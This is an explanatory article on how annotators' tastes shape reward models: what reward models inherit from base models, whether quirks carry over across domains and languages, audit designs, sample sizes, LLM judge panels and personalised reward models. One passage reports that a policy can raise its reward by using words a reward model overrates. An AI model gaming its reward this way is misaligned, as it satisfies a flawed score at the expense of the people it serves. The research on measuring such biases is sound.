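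Reward models don't usually score single-word answers about the greatest thing in the world. Preference datasets probably contain few comparisons that bear on such questions, and where the labels provide little information, training on them does little to displace the base model's preferences. Reward models may therefore inherit less from the base model on features such as length, which varies in almost every labelled pair. Bharadwaj and colleagues' four reward models would allow a rough check, since two come from each of two model families, but the paper's main results average over all four.

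ArmoRM, which supplied most of the Skywork labels, is itself built on Llama 3 8B, so a Gemma-based reward model trained on those labels could acquire Llama's preferences. In the Skywork runs, the Gemma-based model did move towards agency words, but the Llama-based model moved towards communion words, so the labels weren't simply pulling both models towards Llama's original preferences.

### Telling the origins apart

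Researchers can measure the annotator's contribution by changing the labels while keeping the pairs and the base model the same, as Lee and colleagues did when they compared labels from people and from PaLM 2. They can measure what the reward model inherits from its base model by changing the base model and keeping the labels the same, as Christian and colleagues did. They can also measure how strongly a trained reward model responds to one feature of an answer by changing only that feature, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. The same rewritten pairs can show whether the reward model exaggerates the annotator's preferences, but only if the annotator who labelled the training data also judges them.

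A single experiment could combine all three changes. Suppose two annotators label the same training pairs, and researchers train a reward model on each set of labels from each of two base models. They then use rewritten pairs to measure how much being a list adds to an answer's score. They measure the annotators in the same way, converting how often each one picks the list into a lead on the score scale. The results might look like this invented example:

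| | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator's own lead for lists | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Reward model from base model M | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Reward model from base model N | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The reward model built on base model M favours lists by 0.3 more than the one built on N, whichever annotator's labels are used, so that difference comes from the base model. Switching annotators changes the preference for lists by 1.2 with either base model. The annotators themselves differ by only 0.8, so training has exaggerated the difference between them by half.

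Nobody appears to have run this experiment. It would need several training runs for each combination, because two reward models trained on the same labels from the same base model can also differ by chance.

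## Do an annotator's quirks carry over to other domains and datasets?

Most of what a reward model learns from one dataset also helps it predict the labels in others. It is much less clear whether the annotator's quirks carry over too, because nearly all published tests change the annotators, the prompts and the answers at once.

An annotator's quirk carries over when a reward model learns it from labels in one domain and applies it in another domain that the annotator never labelled. Suppose GPT-4 labels only chat answers and tends to choose the ones with lists, and a reward model trained on those labels then scores programming answers. GPT-4's habit has carried over if the model gives extra points to explanations in list form and wouldn't have done so if another annotator had labelled the same chat answers.

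The chat labels don't determine whether an annotator's quirk will carry over to other domains, because a rule that adds 1.0 to every list fits them as well as a rule that adds 1.0 only to lists in chat. Which rule the network learns depends on how it represents lists and code, and therefore on its base model and training as well as on the annotator. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proposes connectivity as a measure of this problem. Connectivity is low when two scoring rules can agree on nearly all the training pairs and still disagree widely about the answers in a new test set.

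### Two judges and two domains

A clean test needs two judges who both label the same chat pairs and the same code pairs. Researchers would train one reward model on each judge's chat labels, starting from the same base model, and test both reward models on both judges' code labels. The results might look like this invented example:

| Reward model | Accuracy on judge 1's code labels | Accuracy on judge 2's code labels |
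|---|---|---|
| Trained on judge 1's chat labels | 75% | 68% |
| Trained on judge 2's chat labels | 69% | 74% |

On code, the models average 74.5% on labels from the judge whose labels they were trained on and 68.5% on the other judge's, so the annotator-specific part is 6 points.

All four numbers are necessary. With only the top row, the 7-point gap might mean that judge 2's code labels are harder to predict. With only the left-hand column, the 6-point gap might mean that judge 1's chat labels are better training data. Averaging over both judges rules out both explanations.

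The annotator-specific part can't be larger than the rate at which the judges disagree, because when they agree on a pair, a model's choice matches both or neither. If they disagree on 20% of the code pairs, a gap of 6 points means that the models match their own judge on 65% of the disputed pairs, where 50% would mean no carry-over. Running the same test on new chat pairs would show how much of the effect carries over from chat to code. If the gap on chat were 10 points, 60% of it would have carried over.

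The 6 points would include the effect of any difference between the judges, so they could reflect one judge's greater skill at spotting mistakes as well as the other's preference for lists. A preference shared by both judges would not show up. None of the cross-dataset studies described below uses this design, although several hold some of the same factors fixed.

### From one dataset to another

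In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on each of six datasets and tested them on the others. Three of the datasets concern helpfulness and three concern harmlessness. Anthropic Helpful and Anthropic Harmless are the two parts of HH-RLHF. These are the accuracies for the models based on Llama 3.1:

| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on UltraFeedback |
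|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.6% | 67.8% | 71.5% |
| HelpSteer3 | 61.0% | 79.3% | 73.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 64.7% | 71.3% | 77.3% |

| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic Harmless | Tested on PKU-SafeRLHF | Tested on RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5% | 92.6% | 90.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9% | 89.3% | 81.2% |
| RAIL | 70.2% | 96.5% | 91.1% |

Each column compares models on the same test. Averaged across these models and a matching set based on Qwen3, reward models were right 80.2% of the time when trained on the test's own dataset and 75.0% when trained on another. The drop was much larger for helpfulness (8.4 points) than for harmlessness (2.0 points).

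Oddly, models trained on either of the other harmlessness datasets predicted PKU-SafeRLHF's labels better than the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself. The model trained on RAIL did best, with less than a third as many training pairs as the PKU-SafeRLHF model. Any quirks the PKU-SafeRLHF model learned from its labels gave it no visible advantage in predicting those labels.

People labelled HelpSteer3 and GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, so the datasets have different annotators, like the two judges in the invented example. The Llama models average 78.3% on their own dataset and 72.4% on the other. This gap of 5.9 points almost exactly matches the invented one, but it can't be attributed to the annotators because each dataset also has its own prompts and answers. The preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 275 in UltraFeedback (in Anthropic Helpful, they average only 56). HelpSteer3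 also includes code and many languages. Le and colleagues acknowledge that prompts, response styles, labelling procedures and annotators' standards all change together in their tests, so they can't separate the effects.

An earlier comparison by Shen and colleagues has the same problem. They trained reward models on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and votes from Chatbot Arena, then tested them on RewardBench. At every training size, UltraFeedback gave the best results on chat, PKU-SafeRLHF on safety and HH-RLHF on reasoning. The first two results could reflect what the datasets are about. The third is harder to explain that way, because HH-RLHF's crowd workers were judging ordinary conversations.

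Shen and colleagues also found that training on more pairs from a dataset raised accuracy on new pairs from the same dataset but often left RewardBench scores unchanged, and sometimes lowered them. This would happen if the added pairs mostly taught the model things peculiar to the dataset. Those could be its annotators' tastes, but also its topics or the kind of answers it contains. For instance, the two answers in a typical HH-RLHF pair are much more alike than those in a typical UltraFeedback pair.

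The way annotators are asked to judge answers can also change the labels. HH-RLHF's workers chose between two answers, while GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback's answers on scales. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) describes cases in which ratings and direct comparisons of the same two answers favoured different ones. The paper attributes the conflict to systematic changes in what annotators prefer under the two procedures. A difference between two datasets' labels may therefore come from the judging procedure.

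### Similar losses without a change of annotator

A reward model can lose about 5 points even when the annotators stay the same. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) trained reward models on English Reddit answers to questions about law, science and general knowledge, with Reddit users' preferences as the labels. They tested the models on machine translations into Korean, Thai and Chinese. The translations kept the original preferences, so the annotators didn't change.

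The English-trained models averaged 62% accuracy on the translations, compared with 66% for models trained on translated posts. The gap disappeared when Wu and Choudhury used unlabeled translated posts to train the model to represent English and translated text similarly. They also had a language model rewrite the training posts in formal English. Models trained on the rewritten posts were 67% accurate on posts in the original, messier style, compared with 73% for models trained on the original posts. Changing only the language or the tone lowered accuracy by 4 to 6 points, about as much as moving between Le and colleagues' datasets.

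*MASPRM* (2025) reports a similar pattern for reward models trained on language models' own attempts at problems, with no annotator choosing between answers. The reward model guides a search for a solution. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the share of questions answered correctly was 62.5% without a trained reward model, 82.9% with one trained on GSM8K and 73.6% with one trained on harder maths problems. Across this and three similar comparisons, a reward model from another dataset provided 54% to 59% of the gain that the dataset's own model provided, a shortfall that annotators' tastes could not have caused.

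How well a reward model transfers also depends on how it is trained. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained several systems from Llama 3.1 8B on UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning about maths, code and logic. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model was right about 94% of the time on new UltraInteract pairs, but did worse than random guessing on RewardBench's reasoning questions. They also used DPO to train a judge that writes out its reasoning before it chooses. This judge was slightly less accurate on UltraInteract, at 90.2%, but scored 87.2% on the RewardBench questions, compared with 76.6% for the Llama model before this training. Both systems learned from the same preference data, so the labels alone can't explain why the judge transferred so much better.

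In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) improved a reward model's transfer by training it to write the preferred answers while it learned to score them. They trained Gemma 2B on 400,000 pairs from the Unified Feedback collection and tested it on two other preference datasets.

| Training method | Unified Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
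|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| Reward model that also practises writing | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

The writing practice helped most on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and hardly changed accuracy on new pairs from the training collection. Yang and colleagues propose that ordinary training distorts useful features of the base model and that the writing practice protects them. If so, a reward model may transfer badly because training has damaged those features, even if its annotators had no unusual preferences.

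### Changing less at a time

Le and colleagues' main experiment comes closer to changing only the annotator. They trained a small reward model on half of a dataset's labels and had it relabel the other half. They then trained a large reward model on the new labels and compared it with one of the same size trained on the original labels. The model trained on the new labels was 1.0 point less accurate on the same dataset and about 1.2 points less accurate on other datasets, so the harm from the weaker labeller carried over more or less in full.

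That damage was small compared with the 5.2 points lost by changing the dataset. But the small reward model had learned to imitate the original annotators, so using its labels was a much milder change than replacing crowd workers with GPT-4. The accuracy figures also don't show whether the small model passed on a taste of its own or just made mistakes. To detect such a taste, the researchers would need to have the small model label pairs from the other datasets too, and check whether the large model agreed with it more often than expected from the original labels.

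Pukdee and colleagues instead tested every reward model on the same UltraFeedback answers, after training the models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. They replaced GPT-4's test labels with labels from Skywork-Reward-V2, which removed the most direct advantage of training on GPT-4's judgements.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 74.8% |
| Reddit preferences | 78.4% |
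| UltraFeedback | 82.2% |

The UltraFeedback model still did best, which suggests that familiar kinds of prompts and answers helped it. But GPT-4 and Skywork's model may have similar preferences, so some of the advantage could come from the annotator.

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF had low connectivity with the test set, meaning that their pairs did little to determine how the model should score UltraFeedback's answers. Connectivity doesn't explain all the results, because the Reddit data had the highest connectivity but did worse than UltraFeedback. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to UltraFeedback's wider gaps between scores, which make a small error less likely to reverse a choice.

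### Habits that stop at a language border

Some quirks may not carry over because the new domain lacks the features they depend on. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) took reward models trained on human ratings in one language and used them to train policies in another. The resulting policies were usually better than the starting policies, and sometimes better than policies trained with a reward model in their own language.

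Wu and colleagues suspect that this is partly because a reward model learns to overrate certain words in its own language. A Spanish policy can raise its score by using the words that a Spanish reward model overrates, but it rarely produces the German words that a German one overrates. In support, they found that a simple count of the words in a summary predicted reward scores slightly better when the reward model was working in its own language (an R² of 0.65 against 0.63, where 1 would be perfect prediction).

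They also compared using a reward model directly in a new language with training a new one on translated data. Policies improved with the original reward model beat their starting point in 58.8% of comparisons, and those improved with the translated version did so in 57.5%. Both reward models learned from the same ratings, so the original's slightly higher win rate fits the idea that a language barrier protects policies from quirks of wording, although translation errors could also explain it. The barrier would not protect against a preference for length or lists, which exist in every language.

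In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) translated an English collection of 86,000 pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. On translated versions of RewardBench, the English-trained reward models beat those trained in the language of the test by 2.6 to 6.0 points on average. On ordinary chat in Chinese, however, the English-trained models did worse, by 14.0 points with Llama and 11.1 with Qwen. Differences between annotators can't explain either result, because every version of the collection had the same labels.

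### Habits of style in new subjects

The HelpSteer3 reward model for code was swayed by style on RM-Bench, which tests chat as well as code. This is the closest thing to an example of a style habit carrying over to another subject. The model may have applied the standards of the software engineers who labelled its data to other kinds of answers, but no other group labelled the same pairs, so the cause is unknown.

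*One Bias After Another* (2026) suggests that a reward model may not reward length equally across datasets. On RewardBench 2, the scores of a Llama-based reward model from the research institute Ai2 correlated with length at 0.37. A length correction that the researchers had fitted on different data raised the correlation to 0.44. If the bias were the same in both datasets, the correction should have lowered the correlation. The correlation isn't a pure measure of bias, because longer answers may sometimes be better, but length evidently relates to the scores differently in different datasets.

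LLM judges can show the same bias on several tasks. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) planted biases in the instructions given to judges, which then assessed attempts to write code, repair code and write tests. Instructions that favoured long answers, for example, moved the judges' choices in the same direction on all three tasks. This makes carry-over harder to study in datasets where one judge labels everything, because a reward model that favours length in both chat and code may have learned to do so separately from the judge's labels in each domain. To test carry-over, researchers have to leave the judge's labels for the second domain out of the training data.

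A reward model can also fail in a new domain because it does not capture the preferences that matter there. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) tested LLM judges and reward models against software developers' choices in three settings. Panels of human annotators agreed with the developers 12 to 23 points more often than the best model did. The human figures come from only 30 examples, with a margin of error of up to 18 points, so the size of the humans' advantage is very uncertain.

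### Benchmarks have annotators too

*RewardBench 2* (2025) divides reward model evaluations into those that use questions with known answers and those that measure preferences, for example with an LLM judge. A high score on a preference benchmark may partly reflect a taste that the reward model shares with the benchmark's annotators.

In the invented example, the model trained by judge 1 would beat the model trained by judge 2 by 75% to 69% on a code benchmark with judge 1's labels. With judge 2's labels, the model trained by judge 2 would win by 74% to 68%. A developer who saw only one of these benchmarks would conclude that the judge who labeled it had trained the better coding model.

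The choice of pairs matters as much as the choice of annotators. *BiasReducer* builds its style-conflict test from public Chatbot Arena votes, excluding code. It keeps only pairs in which the voter rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting. If it had instead kept the pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer, the same voters would have produced a test that rewards length and formatting.

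Results can also depend on the form of the question. *RM-OPD* (2026) compares two ways of training a language model to judge answers in several subjects. On creative writing, which was not in the training data for either method, one method scored 5.3 points higher than the other when the judge had to find the best of several answers, but 2.8 points lower when it compared two. Neither result alone is enough to conclude which judge transfers better to creative writing.

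A test can rely less on annotators' tastes if the prompt specifies the preference. *RMGAP* (2026) contains 1,097 sets of four answers in different styles, covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety. Each answer comes with three differently worded prompts that ask for what that answer offers. A reward model that always scores the same style highest would be right for only one of the four groups of prompts. This kind of test can reveal a fixed bias toward one style in a new domain without anyone having to decide which style is best in general.

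### Does good transfer mean that the model learned the task?

So far, reward models have mostly worked well on datasets other than the ones they were trained on. In Le and colleagues' tests, models trained on another dataset kept about five-sixths of the accuracy above chance. Crowd workers, paid annotators and GPT-4 produced those datasets under different instructions. If reward models had mainly learned their annotators' quirks, changing the dataset should have reduced accuracy far more. The small losses on harmlessness are especially hard to explain that way.

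Reddit users provide even stronger evidence, because nobody asked them to judge chatbots. With only 10,000 of their preferences, Pukdee and colleagues' reward model matched Skywork's choices on UltraFeedback's answers 78.4% of the time. Many kinds of people and models must share a good part of what these annotators reward.

Labels in different datasets may share biases as well as judgments of quality. In each of Le and colleagues' three helpfulness datasets, the preferred answer was the longer one in 56% to 59% of pairs. If some of that preference for longer answers is a bias, a reward model that learned it from one dataset would predict labels in the other two more accurately, and this would count as good transfer. Accuracy on other people's labels can therefore overstate how much of the task a reward model has learned, for the same reason that accuracy on held-out annotators from one team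 can.

Much of the ability of Yang and colleagues' reward model to predict preferences on MT-Bench apparently came from features the base model had before it was trained on annotators' labels. They trained another version in which the base model's weights stayed fixed and only a small scoring layer learned from the 400,000 pairs. This version was 8.3 points less accurate than the fully trained model on new pairs from the training collection, but only 1.7 points less accurate on MT-Bench, at 69.5%.

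## How can annotator effects be measured and reduced?

Developers can measure most annotator effects if they record who made each choice and collect several labels for some pairs. Reducing the effects is harder because most remedies don't remove preferences the annotators share.

### An audit in five steps

No single test covers every kind of annotator effect, so an audit has to combine several.

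| Step | What it can detect | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record annotator IDs | Uneven workloads, such as a few people supplying most labels | Anybody's preferences |
| 2. Test the reward model on held-out annotators | Individual biases that didn't cancel out in training | A bias that both groups of annotators share |
| 3. Predict the annotator from the choices | Stable, distinctive tastes | Whether the reward model learned those tastes |
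| 4. Have a second source relabel a sample | Preferences common to the first source but not the second | Which source is right, or a bias they share |
| 5. Fit a mixed-effects model with annotator terms | Which features each annotator and source favours, and how strongly | How much of the average preference is bias |

An annotator's ID can be a random code, stored with the time of the label, the order in which the answers appeared and the version of the instructions. For an LLM judge, the ID should identify the exact model and prompt, since changing either can change the labels. Some answer pairs also have to go to several annotators so that their biases can be compared.

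To measure annotator effects, developers leave all of some annotators' judgments out of training, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT's labellers. They then compare the reward model's accuracy on new pairs judged by the training annotators and by the held-out ones. They should assign these pairs to the two groups at random so that neither group gets harder ones.

To test whether annotators have distinctive tastes, developers can train a classifier to guess who made a set of choices. They should train another classifier on the same prompts and answers without the choices, because the prompts alone can identify annotators who work on different subjects. Only the improvement over that baseline is evidence of taste. The classifier also needs to see many choices by the same annotator at once. If one annotator picks the answer written as a list in 82% of pairs and another does so in 62%, the best guess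 about which of them made a single choice is right only 60% of the time, compared with about 95% for a set of 50 choices.

Relabelling works best when the second source differs as much as possible from the first. The first source should also relabel some pairs, to show how often it disagrees with itself. While building Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues relabelled pairs that people had verified using search engines and language models. Unaided LLMs matched the verified labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones, while people working without LLM tools matched 81% and 76%. Agreement was therefore 12 points lower on subjective pairs for the LLMs but only 5 points lower for the people, which suggests that the LLMs differed from the verifiers in taste as well as in accuracy. Developers can test whether such a difference matters by training a reward model on each source's labels,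 and the judge-by-domain design extends that comparison to new subjects.

The last step estimates all the preferences together. For length, a suitable model is

log-odds that annotator k prefers A = (quality of A − quality of B) + (β + b + u_k) × (extra length of A)

Here β is the average preference for length, b is how much the annotator's source differs from that average, and u_k is how much annotator k differs from the source. A mixed-effects model treats the u_k as draws from a common distribution and estimates its spread. This pulls the estimates for people with few labels towards the average, so someone who picked the longer answer in nine out of ten pairs isn't automatically treated as extreme. But β still combines the real value of length with any bias the annotators share, and by Ferrara and colleagues' theorem, more votes cannot separate the two.

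Extra terms of this kind can clearly reveal a judge's habits when those habits have nothing to do with quality. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of placing an advertisement in a chatbot's answer. Its Bradley-Terry model had a term for the order of presentation but none for individual annotators. For ads marked as sponsored, the paper estimates that if two placements were equally good and the judge didn't call a tie, Gemini 3.1 Pro would choose the version shown second 70% of the time, compared with 48% for people.

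### How many labels an audit needs

Suppose a reward model is right about 70% of the time for its training annotators, and a developer wants to detect a drop of 3 points for held-out ones. That is roughly the gap that InstructGPT's reward models showed. The standard formula for the number of pairs in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.03² ≈ 3,700

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size. The product 0.7 × 0.3 is the variance of a single right-or-wrong result. The audit therefore needs 3,700 pairs from training annotators and 3,700 from held-out annotators. Detecting a gap half as large would require four times as many pairs.

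Having both groups label the same pairs reduces the number of labels needed, because only pairs on which their labels differ can contribute to the gap. InstructGPT's labellers disagreed on about 27% of comparisons. At that rate, about 2,400 shared pairs would be enough, which would require 4,800 labels instead of 7,400.

The 3,700 figure assumes that every result is independent, which isn't true of labels from the same person. If the model's successes on two labels by one annotator have a correlation of ρ, and each annotator supplies m labels, the required number grows by a factor of

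1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ρ = 0.02 and 100 labels per person, the factor is 3, so each group needs about 11,000 labels from 110 people. Asking fewer people for more labels doesn't help much, because one annotator's labels are never worth more than 1/ρ = 50 independent ones. Each group therefore needs at least 74 people, whereas InstructGPT had about 40 training labellers in total.

People who work under the same conditions may also make similar judgments. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. They note that nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF annotators, so a pilot study would have to estimate it.

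Counting several votes on one pair as separate observations also overstates the evidence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, repeatedly drew sets of 100 pairs that ten LLM judges had labelled. In one category of pairs, a test gave a significant result for 79% of the sets when it treated all 1,000 votes as independent, and for 52% when it counted each pair once.

### Annotators whose judgement changes

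A mixed-effects model with one fixed term per annotator assumes that each annotator's preferences stay the same. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters working under prolonged strain might come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support, which would violate that assumption.

Their arithmetic shows why a modest effect could matter. If raters produce 20% of labels under strain, and strain raises their chance of picking the supportive answer by 15 percentage points, the overall rate rises by 3 points. A rise from 50% to 53% makes the reward for supportive answers 0.12 higher than for the alternatives. If β, the strength of the penalty in policy training, is 0.1, the ideal policy's odds of giving a supportive answer would more than triple.

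These numbers are illustrative, because the paper offers a hypothesis and a protocol but no measurements. To test the hypothesis directly, a company would need to check whether raters' choices drift during a session or with exposure to distressing material. It could also check whether many raters' choices shift at once after a new policy or a surge in sensitive content. The proposed pilot study uses only public models and would compare three successive training stages of one model on 200 prompts. It could show whether the emotional style in question is measurable, but not whether raters' working conditions caused it.

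### Keeping annotators separate

A model can predict each person's choices separately instead of learning one score for everybody, and developers can then decide how to combine the predictions. In jury learning, by Gordon and colleagues, the developer chooses the mix of annotators on a jury, and the model predicts how they would vote. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe it as a way to keep dissenting views that a majority label would discard. Davani and colleagues trained a shared network with a separate output for each annotator, and found that preserving individual views can work better than majority voting on subjective tasks. Both the Gordon and Davani projects classified texts and did not score chatbot answers.

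A separate output for each annotator is no use for somebody new. Many personalised reward models avoid this problem by learning a few scoring functions for everyone, plus a set of weights for each person:

person's score for A = w₁V₁(x, A) + w₂V₂(x, A) + … + w_K V_K(x, A)

Each person's preferences can be modelled as a weighted mix of K shared reward functions, one of which might reward brevity and another warmth. A new person then needs only K weights, which can be estimated from a few choices. *LoRe* (2025) tested this approach on PRISM, using 643 people for training and another 643 as new users. Accuracy for the new users rose steadily as more of their choices were included, while two earlier methods hardly improved. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) combines the approach with jury learning by using personalised reward models as the jurors.

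The main difficulty is getting suitable data. The method in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) requires different people to judge the same prompts, which PRISM's original design does not allow. For one of its datasets, the paper used a language model to simulate 84 users with assigned traits.

The benefits of personalising reward models are still modest. For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash write two answers to a person's question, one that met the person's particular wishes and one that avoided them. Fine-tuned reward models, most of them personalised, chose the right answer 49% to 68% of the time, depending on the method and subject. Gemini 3 Flash, judging the answers with no information about the person, was right 72% to 76% of the time.

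That comparison puts the personalised methods at a disadvantage. The dataset has only one question per person, so the researchers had to adapt methods designed for longer histories. Gemini wrote both answers, and human raters scored the rejected ones slightly lower for general helpfulness (about 4.4 out of 5, against 4.9), so a judge could do well without knowing the person's tastes. But *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) also reports weak results. Its reward models' scores for personalised answers had a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings, similar to the stronger LLM judges.

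Personalised models don't remove a shared bias either, because it affects everybody's weights and the verdict of any jury drawn from the same pool.

### Panels of LLM judges

How well a panel of LLM judges cancels their individual biases depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel provides about as much information as

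n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain and colleagues measured this on preference pairs. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured it on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the reference.

| Panel | Correlation between errors | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, each with two prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
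| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |

The three frontier judges were the most accurate, at 91% to 93%, but when one was wrong, the others often were too. In Kohli's main test, the panel of nine was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. In two similar tests, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even when they used the correct answers.

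Choosing judges from different companies isn't enough to make their errors independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about mixing model families that share a prompt. Hossain and colleagues got more independent information by adding five small open models to six frontier ones, which raised the panel's value from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. Yet the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority vote of the three frontier judges in the table. Some of the "errors" in these studies may be tastes that the judges share with each other but not with the reference annotators, and voting can't remove those either.

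In the advertising benchmark, for example, Ai and colleagues placed an ad at one of four positions in each answer, then asked people to choose between two placements or call a tie. They tested how well eight LLM judges predicted these choices. They also tested Qwen3-8B, a small model they had trained on human labels using DPO, which doesn't use a separate reward model. Random guessing would score 33%.

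| Judge | Ads marked as sponsored | Unmarked ads |
|---|---|---|
| Best single LLM judge | 48.1% | 50.3% |
| Majority vote of eight LLM judges | 47.9% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-8B trained on human labels | 50.5% | 55.8% |

Voting hardly changed the result, partly because the judges shared a preference. When ads were unmarked, people on the whole preferred them late in the answer, while seven of the eight judges preferred them after it.

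The trained judge's lead may partly reflect its annotators' habits rather than a better understanding of ads. The researchers split their data by conversation, not by annotator, so the same people probably supplied both training and test labels. Qwen learned, in part, how readily these annotators called a tie. With unmarked ads, it correctly predicted 53% of their ties, compared with 3% to 38% for the eight judges. Only a test on held-out annotators would show how much of its lead applies to other people.

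Panels are more useful when answers are objectively right or wrong. Liu and colleagues compared their best reward model with a panel of the LLMs that had helped to label their data. The panel scored 2.4 and 4.4 points higher on two benchmarks that focus on correctness. The reward model did better on the other five, and averaged 88.6% across all seven, compared with 86.0% for the panel.

An alternative to voting is to have a second model check the first one's reasoning. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) added misleading cues to questions with known answers, such as a claim that experts recommend a certain option. One model answered, and another read its reasoning before giving the final answer. Choosing the best checker for each type of cue raised accuracy from 80.5% to 88.4%, compared with 82.4% for the best single checker. This requires an extra model call for every judgement,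 and the developer must know which type of bias is present. A model that resists a bias when answering alone may still be a poor checker. Kimi K2.5 was right 87.5% of the time when told that most people had chosen a certain option, but only 40% of the time when checking another model's answers to such questions.

### Writing the preference down

Annotators may choose differently because one wants brevity and another wants detail. If each pair comes with a written statement of what to look for, their choices no longer conflict, and a reward model that reads the statement can learn both preferences. Liu and colleagues report from early experiments that mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to make reward models learn superficial features such as text format. One possible reason is that the opposing preferences cancelled out, leaving format as the most consistent clue. Writing specifications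 in advance improved LLM labelling and helped avoid the problem. They give no figures for this and call the findings under-studied.

Figures exist for using written criteria to help human annotators. In each case, the annotators' work was used to train a reward model that had an average benchmark score of 71.0 before this training.

| What annotators had | Reward model's score |
|---|---|
| Only the conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
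| Written criteria for each pair as well | 72.1 |
| Criteria, search engines and language models | 74.2 |

The written criteria added 0.7 points and the tools another 2.1. Each method used a different subset of the data, and reward models trained on the subsets beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain from the criteria alone could easily be chance. The full procedure took up to five minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, and the annotation lasted about nine months.

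The preferences of whoever writes the criteria can also influence every label. In this project, language models including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o drafted the criteria, and people checked and edited the ones used for the human-verified pairs. If the drafts favour thorough answers, careful annotators will apply that preference more consistently than they would have applied their own.

### Privacy and minority preferences

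Annotator IDs and the bias estimates from an audit are personal data if anybody can link them to a worker. An estimate might show that someone prefers religious answers or favours men's names, and an employer could use it to decide whom to dismiss. Random codes offer only partial protection, because if 50 choices are enough to tell two annotators apart, someone who has a worker's choices from another project might be able to match them to a code. Developers can reduce the risk by separately storing the key that links codes to workers, deleting individual estimates after the audit and publishing only how widely the annotators vary. They could also issue new codes for each batch. This would still link each person's votes within a batch, but would leave less data for estimating their tastes.

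Some methods don't need annotators' identities. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) used anonymous comparisons to learn the main ways in which people's preferences differ, then adapted to new users by asking them a few questions. They tested the method on physical control tasks, not on language models. Reward models that output a range of scores for each answer also don't need identities. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) reviews these models.

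A more basic objection is that removing annotator effects can erase minority preferences. A mixed-effects model fits the same kind of term for a worker who rewards padding and for one of the few who want advice that draws on their faith, so dropping everyone with a large term would remove both. BA-DPO and counter-example training carry a similar risk because they suppress whatever feature the developer names. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed criteria may not fully capture minority preferences. They also prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those that annotators couldn't decide on, which probably removed many of the cases where such preferences would show.

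Fact-checking can distinguish some annotator errors from preferences. If an annotator often chooses answers with false statements, developers can correct those labels without overriding anyone's taste. Where annotators differ in taste, developers can report how a correction would affect each group before applying it. Jury learning lets developers give a minority more seats on the jury, but a jury that decides by majority will still outvote a group with one seat in ten. To serve both the minority and the majority, a chatbot must be able to give them different answers.
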